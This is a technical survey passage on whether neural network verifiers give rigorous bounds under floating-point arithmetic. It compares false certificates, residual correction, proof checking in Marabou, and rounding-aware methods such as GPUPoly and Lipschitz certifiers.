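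Elimination becomes slow as the number of constraints grows. Ten upper and ten lower limits on a variable can produce 100 new inequalities. If 50 of those limit the next variable from above and 50 from below, eliminating it can produce 2,500. Even though the program removes many redundant inequalities, elimination took longer than the other two methods on the larger LPs. The final tool, RlpSolver, therefore uses elimination only when there are few constraints. Otherwise, it uses Jansson's method if many limits are infinite and residual correction if few are. If the chosen method fails, it uses elimination. This rule kept the running time low but gave the tightest bound on only 272 of the 575 LPs.

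The program-analysis results do not transfer directly to neural networks. The infinite bounds that made residual correction look worst in program analysis do not occur in verification LPs. Full elimination is also impractical with thousands of neurons, because the number of inequalities grows as variables are eliminated. Back-substitution eliminates variables too, but it avoids this growth by keeping a single inequality throughout.

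## Do current network verifiers make their bounds rigorous?

Most current network verifiers do not make their bounds rigorous. Many treat the answer of an LP or MIP solver as exact, and the few that control their own rounding mostly avoid such solvers. Some newer tools write proofs that a separate program can check, but they differ in how they handle approximate multipliers.

### False certificates from a complete verifier

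*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) warned, citing Neumaier and Shcherbina, that a floating-point solver might wrongly declare that a property holds or fails. It also mentioned reports of wrong results from Reluplex, an early network verifier. The survey treated the problem as a reason to prefer methods that don't need such a solver.

By 2021, two groups had shown that a verifier based on a MIP solver could certify false claims. Both studied MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, which in exact arithmetic would always either prove a property or find a counterexample. MIPVerify encodes the network as a MIP and passes it to a standard solver. It first solves LPs and MIPs to tighten the neuron bounds, so a solver error can corrupt the variable box as well as the final answer.

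In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) designed networks for which MIPVerify certified false claims, whether it used the commercial solvers Gurobi and CPLEX or the free solver GLPK. The claims were false even for a network computed in exact arithmetic, so the error was in the verification itself. A safe dual bound would have prevented it, provided that the neuron bounds were also proven.

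Zombori and colleagues also point out that verifiers based on linear programming give no hard guarantee of precision. The developers of some verifiers, including Reluplex and nnenum, had considered the problem but chose floating-point arithmetic for speed.

Jia and Rinard used trained image classifiers instead of specially designed networks. They looked for images that a network misclassified even though MIPVerify had certified that no such image existed. They tested 320 combinations of a test image and a way of running the network, and found a misclassified image for 82 of them. Rounding errors in running the network contributed to these failures, so a rigorous bound for the network in exact arithmetic would not have ruled out all of them.

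CROWN, which uses back-substitution, gives looser bounds than MIPVerify and was less prone to false certificates. It proved robustness for 29 of 32 ordinary test images of handwritten digits, but for none of the altered versions that Jia and Rinard had chosen because MIPVerify could only just certify them. CROWN's relaxation loosens its bounds by more than rounding error usually does, which protects it in practice. But this protection is not guaranteed, and when Jia and Rinard could choose the network's weights, they obtained false certificates from CROWN as well.

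### The proposed remedies

Jia and Rinard reject the idea of verifying a slightly larger set of inputs than necessary, for example by proving robustness for ε = 0.1 and claiming it only for ε = 0.09999. They object that nothing guarantees that the solver's error stays within that margin. They consider two better remedies, an exact MIP solver and a conservative one that uses directed rounding.

They raise three objections to the exact solver:

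- Nobody had studied how fast it would be on networks, and they expected it to be too slow.
- The program that builds the MIP, including its neuron bounds, would have to be exact too.
- The result would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and they knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

The objection about speed is weaker now that exact solvers such as the one in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* have improved, but that progress was measured mostly on sparse benchmarks, and many network layers are dense. The second objection is too strict, because rounding the neuron bounds and slopes outwards is enough for a proof. The third objection applies to any proof about the exact network, including one based on a safe dual bound.

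Jia and Rinard cite Neumaier and Shcherbina for the conservative solver, which they expect to take less computation than exact solving. They call the result "sound and nearly complete". It is not fully complete because the verifier cannot decide a case whose margin is smaller than the bound loss.

They also suggest restricting weights and neuron values to multiples of fixed step sizes. If the steps are coarse enough, the program can remove the error completely by rounding each result to the nearest permitted value. This changes the network to suit the verifier, and researchers knew less about training such networks robustly.

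### Verifiers that control their own rounding

ERAN, a collection of verification methods, handles rounding rigorously without an LP solver. Its GPU program, GPUPoly, performs back-substitution in interval arithmetic. ERAN was the only public verifier, apart from Murray's own, that Murray (2026) knew to account for floating-point errors and to have been demonstrated on networks of the size tested in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

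According to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), this protection doubles the memory GPUPoly needs and more than doubles the number of floating-point operations. GPUPoly also cannot use the standard libraries for matrix calculations, because they do not round in the required directions.

The intervals can also become too wide to prove much. When Murray tested GPUPoly in single precision on five image classifiers, the published version proved almost nothing on four of them. Even a modified version that allowed too little for rounding lost most of its certificates on three. This fits the earlier estimate that single-precision rounding error can be much larger than a correction on a large network, although GPUPoly's intervals also allow for rounding when the network runs.

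PyRAT also has a rigorous mode, but its guarantee covers only the CPU version. Tsao and Talbot explain that the GPU version relies on PyTorch, a deep-learning library that doesn't let programs control the rounding direction. The CPU version is slow because it has to switch the processor's rounding mode frequently.

Recent research code varies just as much. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) states that it computes its certificates in double precision without directed rounding, except for one group of certificates that it verifies again. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) uses a more careful verifier, which treats the stored weights as exact numbers, builds the required polynomials in exact fractions and rounds the resulting bounds outwards. The verifier may reject a candidate using ordinary floating-point arithmetic,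 but it needs outward-rounded bounds to accept one. Neumaier and Shcherbina divide the work between fast and rigorous arithmetic in much the same way.

General software verifiers can also check the code that runs the network. In the tests in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), one such tool, ESBMC in its basic configuration, solved 162 of 912 tasks and gave no wrong answers, but ran out of time or memory on the rest.

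### A comparison on nine networks

Tsao and Talbot presented a small comparison of verifiers at a workshop in July 2026, along with their own solver, JET. JET uses directed rounding to enclose every value in an interval, without solving any LPs, and runs on either a CPU or a GPU. It assumes that the property fails and uses the network's equations, forwards and backwards, to narrow the intervals. If the intervals become contradictory, that part of the input region contains no counterexample. Otherwise, JET tests the midpoint, splits an input interval in half and continues.

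The test networks came from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark in the 2025 international competition for network verifiers. Half of its 100 instances have a counterexample. Tsao and Talbot chose nine instances and allowed five minutes for each. They switched off the verifiers' attack features, which search for counterexamples before attempting a proof.

| Tool | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
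| α,β-CROWN, CPU | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, CPU and GPU | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, CPU | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, CPU | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, CPU and GPU | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Most of the missing answers were timeouts. α,β-CROWN, which combines back-substitution with branching, also returned "unknown" three times across its two versions, and NeuralSAT stopped with a solver error on the last network. In all five wrong answers, a verifier reported that a network was safe although it had a counterexample.

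In the competition itself, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no errors on this benchmark. Both ran with attacks enabled and used a MIP solver. When an attack finds a counterexample, the verifier does not need to attempt a proof, so a fault in its proof procedure stays hidden. If the attack misses an existing counterexample, that fault can still lead to a wrong answer.

Nine networks are too few to estimate how often such errors occur. The five wrong answers came from only two of them, and every network had a single hidden layer. Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to floating-point arithmetic, but they describe no test that would rule out an ordinary programming mistake.

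The results also don't show that MIP solvers are the main source of error. NeuralSAT, which relies on one, gave the most correct answers. JET was right both times it reached a conclusion, but each time it had found a counterexample, so it never proved a network safe in this test. PyRAT's CPU version did so once.

Tsao and Talbot separately tested Gurobi on a system of equations with sines and cosines. An interval solver, IBEX, returned narrow ranges that are guaranteed to contain a solution. Three of Gurobi's six values lay outside the nearest ranges, but by at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, far less than a normal solver tolerance. The test confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but provides little evidence about false bounds in network LPs.

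### Marabou's proofs

Marabou can write a proof that a simpler program can check, so the verifier itself does not have to be trustworthy. It solves LPs and splits undecided neurons into active and inactive cases. Its proof is a tree of these splits, with a Farkas vector at every leaf to show that the remaining linear constraints have no solution.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes the test for each leaf. Marabou writes all the linear constraints as equations Ax = 0 with limits on the variables. The checker forms the weighted sum of the equations' left-hand sides, which must be zero, and computes the largest value this sum could take within those limits. If that value is negative, the constraints contradict each other.

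One of their examples contains the equation y − f₂ − 2f₃ = 0, where f₂ and f₃ are ReLU outputs and so cannot be negative. A counterexample would need y ≤ −1, which would make the left-hand side at most −1 instead of zero, so no counterexample exists.

Suppose an inaccurate solver also gives a multiplier of 0.0001 to an unrelated equation, f₁ − b₃ = 0. If both variables lie between −1 and 1, this raises the largest value by at most 0.0002, to −0.9998, which still proves the contradiction.

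This is the corrected Farkas test from residual correction, so the checker can accept approximate multipliers unchanged. It must still do its own arithmetic exactly or with safe rounding.

Marabou also records lemmas, which are tighter variable limits it deduces during the search. For example, if the output of a ReLU is at most 5, its input must also be at most 5. The proof needs a vector to show that the output is at most 5 and a rule for the step from output to input.

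On one query in the tests, Marabou either ran out of memory or finished with a proof that failed the check, depending on the configuration. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability. Without a proof to check, the user would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

### Shrinking the proofs

Marabou stores every lemma it finds, so its proofs can contain hundreds of thousands of vectors. Isac and colleagues remove unnecessary lemmas in two stages. The program first traces which lemmas each leaf depends on, directly or through other lemmas, and deletes the rest. It then checks whether the contradiction at a leaf requires all the lemmas used there. For example, if the largest possible sum at a leaf is −2 and dropping a lemma would raise it to −1, the sum is still negative, so the contradiction holds without that lemma.

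The table gives averages for three of their six benchmarks, before and after both stages.

| Benchmark | Vectors in the proof | Time to check the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS-Xu (collision avoidance) | 302,021 → 52,890 | 66.4 → 7.8 s | 266 → 295 s |
| Cora (image classification) | 49,202 → 8,820 | 1,633 → 266 s | 1,278 → 1,583 s |
| SafeNLP (text classification) | 55,067 → 10,119 | 5.9 → 1.0 s | 14.7 → 14.9 s |

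On the Cora networks, checking a proof originally took longer than finding it. The smaller proofs also save memory. On ACAS-Xu, the original program solved 123 of 180 queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. With the first stage alone, it solved 151 and never ran out of memory, but the other 29 reached the five-hour time limit.

The second stage makes a leaf less tolerant of rounding errors, because removing lemmas moves its largest sum towards zero. A leaf whose largest sum is −2 can tolerate much larger errors than one whose largest sum is −0.000001. The published pseudocode allows the sum to reach exactly zero, which leaves no contradiction. A program could avoid both problems by stopping while the sum is still safely below zero.

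Network size remains the main limit. Isac and colleagues included every competition benchmark that the proof-producing version of Marabou could reasonably handle. The ACAS-Xu networks have 300 ReLUs, and the Cora network has 1,750.

### Certificates in exact fractions

Two proposals from December 2025 require stricter certificates. *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes a checker for two kinds of claim, with the multipliers stored as exact fractions. For infeasibility, the weighted left-hand sides of the constraints Ax ≤ b must sum to exactly zero, and for a bound on a linear expression, they must sum to exactly that expression.

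The checker rejects a certificate with any nonzero residual, even one of 10⁻³⁰. Gokavarapu says that numerical output "can be rationalized" before the check but gives no general method. Converting each floating-point number to a fraction does not remove the residual. In the earlier example with 3x₁ + 3x₂ ≥ 1, a multiplier of 0.3334 becomes 1667/5000. Three times this fraction is 5001/5000, not 1, so the checker rejects the certificate.

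Rounding to a nearby simple fraction would work here because the exact multiplier is 1/3. It is unlikely to work for a trained network, where the exact multipliers depend on products of many 53-digit binary weights and so are rarely simple fractions.

Residual correction is more reliable because the variable limits are also rows of Ax ≤ b, and their multipliers can cancel the residual exactly. In the example with upper limits of 1, the certificate then proves the corrected bound of 0.3330, and the checker accepts it. The strict format therefore works with approximate multipliers, as long as the verifier corrects them before writing the certificate.

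Gokavarapu also proves that an infeasible system with d variables always has a certificate with at most d + 1 non-zero multipliers. This helps when there are many more constraints than variables. The certificate for a large network may still be long, because d includes the variables for every neuron. The worked examples have at most two ReLUs and can be checked by hand.

The companion proposal, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification*, would build such certificates into a complete verifier. It uses the same exact test, so it also rejects unrepaired approximate multipliers. It also shows how to combine certificates. If the verifier splits the input region in two and proves margins of at least 0.3 in one part and 0.2 in the other, the margin is at least 0.2 over the whole region. The proposal outlines how to evaluate the verifier on competition benchmarks.

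### MIP solvers on larger networks

Verifiers still use MIP solvers on networks with millions of parameters, which are far larger than those for which Marabou has produced proofs. In *Solution-Aware Vs Global ReLU Selection*, Liao, Genest and colleagues (2025) first run α,β-CROWN with a short time limit to settle the easy cases. They then solve many small MIPs for the remaining cases, treating only a few important neurons exactly. Their method for choosing those neurons needs about one-sixth as many integer variables as earlier methods for the same accuracy.

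The combination of α,β-CROWN and a MIP solver works on convolutional networks with two million parameters. Depending on the benchmark, it leaves 8% to 15% of cases undecided and takes an average of 46 to 417 seconds per case. These figures don't measure whether its bounds are rigorous. Its proofs of robustness depend on the floating-point arithmetic in both α,β-CROWN and the MIP solver, unless a later step repairs the bounds.

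The same problem affects tools that round carefully in their own code. Tsao and Talbot note that verifiers with safe bound propagation usually call a MIP solver when they need a complete answer, which can undo the protection.

Making a MIP result rigorous would require a proof for every leaf and cut in the solver's search. SCIP 10's exact mode can write certificates for this, but I found no published use of it on neural networks.

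Searches of the literature up to December 2026 also found no network verifier that applies Neumaier and Shcherbina's correction to the bounds from its LPs, or that uses any other exact MIP solver. Marabou's leaf test comes closest, but it proves infeasibility and does not correct a bound on the margin. Such a verifier may still exist. Murray's bibliography, for example, lists *Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP*, whose title suggests a related approach.

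## Does a rigorous bound cover the network as it is executed?

A safe dual bound accounts for the LP solver's errors, but not for the rounding that occurs when the network runs. The verification LP describes a network that computes with real numbers, whereas a deployed network uses floating-point arithmetic, usually in single precision, so its scores differ slightly from those in the LP. A property proved for the real-number network may therefore not hold for the deployed one.

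For example, suppose a machine keeps four significant digits. The right label's score is 1000 + x₁ + x₂ and the wrong label's is 1000 + x₃, where x₁ and x₂ lie between 0.39 and 0.41 and x₃ between 0.59 and 0.61. In exact arithmetic, the smallest margin is 0.39 + 0.39 − 0.61 = 0.17, and a safe dual bound can prove this. But if the machine adds from left to right, it rounds 1000 + x₁ to 1000, then adds x₂ and rounds to 1000 again. It rounds 1000 + x₃ to 1001, so it picks the wrong label for every permitted input. If it added x₁ and x₂ first, both scores would be 1001.

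Some verifiers account for only one of these two errors. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) explains that PyRAT's rigorous mode rounds each operation of the analysis pessimistically but defines the network in real arithmetic. Murray says that α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT assume real arithmetic for both the network and their own calculations.

### Counterexamples to an exact certifier

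Murray tested whether removing the verifier's rounding errors is enough for a bound to cover the network as executed, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions. The certifier relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the input. If an image has margin m and the permitted changes have Euclidean length at most ε, the label cannot change as long as m > Lε.

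Murray found false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers running in single precision, at tiny values of ε between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the larger values normally used to test these networks, a search around every certified test image found no counterexample.

Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors larger. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the change added a million to every neuron of the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This barely affects the network in real arithmetic and leaves the Lipschitz constants unchanged. In single precision, though, the large numbers make the rounding errors about a million times larger.

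The altered network was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% for the original. The certifier declared 9,549 of the 10,000 test images robust, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes to networks for Fashion MNIST (clothing images) and CIFAR-10 (object images) produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued. The certifier made no arithmetic errors in any of these cases.

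### Adding the network's rounding to the LP

A verifier can cover the deployed network by giving every neuron an error variable. Let z and a now stand for the values that the machine actually computes. Each affine equation becomes

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼaⱼ + dᵢ + eᵢ, with −Eᵢ ≤ eᵢ ≤ Eᵢ.

The ReLU needs no error variable because taking the larger of z and 0 involves no rounding.

The limit Eᵢ comes from the standard error formula for a sum of products. Let ω be the largest relative error of one operation, which is 2⁻²⁴ in single precision and 2⁻⁵³ in double precision. Write γₙ = (1 + ω)ⁿ − 1. A sum of n products then has an error of at most γₙ times the sum of the products' absolute values. Adding the constant dᵢ requires one more rounding. Together these give

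Eᵢ = γₙ₊₁ Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|qⱼ + ω|dᵢ| + a tiny term for underflow,

where qⱼ is the largest magnitude that the machine's value of aⱼ can have. The last term covers products too close to zero for the usual relative error to apply. In single precision it is only about n × 10⁻⁴⁵.

The program has to work forwards through the network, because each E depends on limits from the previous layer:

1. Compute E for the layer from the limits on its inputs, rounding up.
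2. Check that no value can overflow, since the formula fails if one does.
3. Bound each z, including its error variable, and build the triangle relaxations from these wider limits.
4. Repeat for the next layer.
5. At the output, give each of the two scores in the margin its own error variable.

The last step is necessary because the network rounds the two scores separately, so their rounding errors may not cancel, even if the two rows of weights are almost identical.

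Residual correction needs no new formula. If the equation for zᵢ has multiplier νᵢ, the residual of eᵢ is −νᵢ, and the correction subtracts |νᵢ|Eᵢ, which is always finite. Back-substitution gives the same result because it replaces νᵢeᵢ with its smallest possible value, −|νᵢ|Eᵢ.

In the four-digit example, computing the right score takes two rounded additions and computing the wrong score takes one. Each addition has an error of at most about 0.5, so the verifier subtracts about 1.5 from the bound of 0.17. The result is −1.33, so the verifier correctly does not certify the network.

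The amount subtracted depends mainly on the precision the network runs in. Suppose a network has ten layers and each neuron has 1,000 inputs. Suppose also that the absolute values of each neuron's products sum to at most 10, and the absolute values of each layer's multipliers sum to 5.

| Precision of the network | Largest error per neuron | Total subtracted from the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Double | about 10⁻¹² | about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
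| Single | about 0.0006 | about 0.03 |
| Half | about 6 | about 300 |

Once the verifier has repaired the multipliers, the network's rounding in single precision can therefore loosen the bound far more than the solver's errors do. More accurate multipliers cannot remove this loss, because it comes from uncertainty about what the network computes.

The LP can use tighter error limits after the first hidden layer. A ReLU's output is never negative, so Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|aⱼ is linear and can replace the worst case Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|qⱼ in the LP. This adds two constraints per neuron, but it helps when the neurons cannot all reach their upper limits together. It is equivalent to letting each weight vary within a narrow interval, as in Jansson's LPs with interval data.

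### Which executions the formula covers

The formula holds for any order of addition, so the verifier does not have to model how a graphics card divides up a sum. The formula assumes the machine rounds to the nearest floating-point number. For other rounding directions, Murray doubles ω.

Some software replaces extremely small numbers with zero to save time. Murray found that TensorFlow does this in single and double precision and offers no supported way to switch it off. The underflow term must then be larger, because each operation can lose up to 2⁻¹²⁶ in single precision, but this loss is still negligible next to ordinary rounding errors.

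Other differences need separate analysis. Activation functions such as the sigmoid introduce further rounding errors. Specialised hardware may multiply in half precision and add in single precision, and optimised code may merge several operations into one. Murray leaves these cases to future work. A verifier that assumes the wrong arithmetic can issue a false certificate even if its LP bound is rigorous.

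General software verifiers don't need such a model because they check the program that runs the network. But the networks in the benchmark from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* have at most 170,000 parameters, while the smallest network in Murray's tests has 216,000.

### FMIPVerify

*Sound Floating-Point Neural Network Verification with MILP* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models the network's rounding in a MIP. Its tool, FMIPVerify, encloses the result of floating-point arithmetic in an interval of real numbers. The deployed network becomes one whose values can vary within those intervals, and FMIPVerify encodes that network exactly as a MIP.

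The intervals play the same role as the error variables above, but the exact encoding avoids the looseness of the triangle relaxation.

Yang and colleagues report that FMIPVerify verifies floating-point networks significantly better than MIPVerify, the tool for which other researchers found false certificates in 2021. According to Murray, Yang's group tested FMIPVerify on images of handwritten digits and clothing reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, which gives 49 inputs instead of the original 784. The networks were about a tenth the size of Murray's.

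Yang and colleagues' abstract describes protection against rounding in the deployed network but not against errors in the MIP solver. Tsao and Talbot's warning about relying on a MIP solver may therefore apply here too.

In single precision, the intervals may often be wide enough to cover the solver's errors, since an error limit of 0.0006 is much larger than a typical solver tolerance of 10⁻⁶. But this is not guaranteed, and in double precision the intervals can be a million times narrower than the tolerance. To account for both kinds of error, a verifier could give the same MIP to an exact solver or require a safe dual bound at every leaf of the search.

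### GPUPoly's outward rounding

GPUPoly accounts for rounding errors in both the analysis and the network during back-substitution. It computes each product in the usual way, then widens the result by one floating-point step in each direction to cover the network's rounding of the product. It then adds the products with directed rounding, which covers the rounding of additions in both the analysis and the network. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* states that the result holds for every rounding mode and every order of addition.

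With this design, a certificate covers the network as executed in the same precision as the analysis. Murray found that ERAN always requests the double-precision version of the analysis, so a user who then runs the network in single precision has a rigorous certificate for a different execution.

Murray had to modify ERAN to get the single-precision version, which verified only 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 test images, partly because single-precision rounding also affects the analysis. Murray's modified GPUPoly removes that effect by running the analysis in double precision and widening each product by the single-precision error. It allows too little rounding error only for the network's additions and inputs, which gives GPUPoly an advantage.

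### The cost in single precision

Murray compared this version of GPUPoly with a new Lipschitz certifier that allows for the network's rounding. The new certifier calculates how far the machine's margin can be from the real-number margin. It subtracts this error once at the original image and once for the changed image, so the test becomes

m̂ − Lε − (E_image + E_changed) > 0,

where m̂ is the margin that the machine computes for the original image.

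The certifier can reduce these errors by also running the network in double precision on the original image. The difference between the two runs is the rounding error on that image, up to the much smaller error of the double-precision run. The double-precision run also shows how large the hidden layers' values are, which allows tighter limits for nearby images.

The table gives the percentage of test images that each method both verified and classified correctly. GPUPoly uses the DeepPoly relaxation, a form of back-substitution with fixed slopes. EMNIST consists of handwritten letters and digits.

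| Test set | DeepPoly, real arithmetic | DeepPoly, single precision | Lipschitz, real arithmetic | Lipschitz, single precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 97.09 | 96.73 | 95.40 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43 | 17.49 | 79.54 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 35.95 | 27.52 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46 | 52.13 | 75.37 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54 | 0.69 | 71.25 | 70.06 |

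On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly verifies more images than the Lipschitz method in real arithmetic, but fewer than a tenth of those images remain verified in single precision. For the Lipschitz method, about three quarters remain verified. Without the extra double-precision run, fewer than half would have remained, or 16.96% of the images.

Neither method lost any certificates after allowing for rounding when the networks ran in double precision, but neither verified anything when they ran in half precision.

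### Why DeepPoly lost so many certificates

Murray attributes the difference to how the errors accumulate. GPUPoly attaches an error to every product in the analysis, and later layers multiply these errors along with the coefficients. The Lipschitz method keeps a single error for each layer and multiplies it by the layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the layer's weights can lengthen a vector.

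Some 256 × 256 matrices whose entries are all 1/16 or −1/16 preserve the length of every vector, so their spectral norm is 1. A layer with such a matrix can still make interval widths grow sixteenfold, because the absolute entries of each row and column sum to 16 and widths, which are never negative, cannot cancel as ordinary coefficients partly can. If the ReLUs do not reduce the widths, six such layers can multiply them by 16⁶ = 2²⁴, enough to turn a single-precision error of 2⁻²⁴ into 1. A double-precision error of 2⁻⁵³ would grow to only about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

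The Lipschitz method would multiply an existing error by 1 at each of these layers. Each layer also adds a new error that depends on the absolute values of the entries, but that error does not grow in the same way afterwards.

The CIFAR-10 result also depends on the task. Rounding errors grow with the size of the whole input, whereas the certifier's normal safety margin, Lε, grows with the permitted change, ε. The input size is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times ε for the 62-class EMNIST network, which has the same hidden layers. Before the extra double-precision run, allowing for rounding reduced the share of images certified by 27.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.16 points on EMNIST.

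Wider layers had a smaller effect. When Murray increased the width of the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons on the HIGGS physics data set, the loss rose from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. The extra run reduced it to at most 1.4 points.

### What this means for LP bounds

The fall from 41.26% to 3.00% measures the effect of carrying intervals through back-substitution, not the loss from a safe dual bound, because GPUPoly does not solve an LP to optimality or use residual correction. With error variables, each neuron instead adds a separate term |ν|E, which does not pass through the other layers. This advantage is smaller if the program computes its neuron bounds by carrying simple intervals forward, because those intervals widen in much the same way as GPUPoly's.

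An LP verifier could also use Murray's error limit without changing its LP. It would compute a safe dual bound for the real-number network and subtract the largest possible difference between the real and executed margins. It needs to subtract this only once, because the LP bounds the margin of every permitted input without using the margin the machine computed for the original image. On the CIFAR-10 network, the sum of the Lipschitz method's two error terms averages 1.09 times Lε before the extra run. The two terms are almost equal because the permitted change is tiny compared with the image, so an LP verifier would subtract about half as much.

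No published experiment appears to have tested either approach with LP bounds on networks of this size. Murray's networks were trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which probably favours the Lipschitz method. But GPUPoly's task was easier, because the box of inputs it checked fits inside the ball used by the Lipschitz method.

The double-precision result is more likely to carry over, since the rounding errors there are tiny compared with ordinary margins. A user who can run the network in double precision could therefore cover its execution and lose almost no certificates. The verifier would still have to compute and subtract the error, because Murray found counterexamples in double precision too, at values of ε between about 10⁻¹⁶ and 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.
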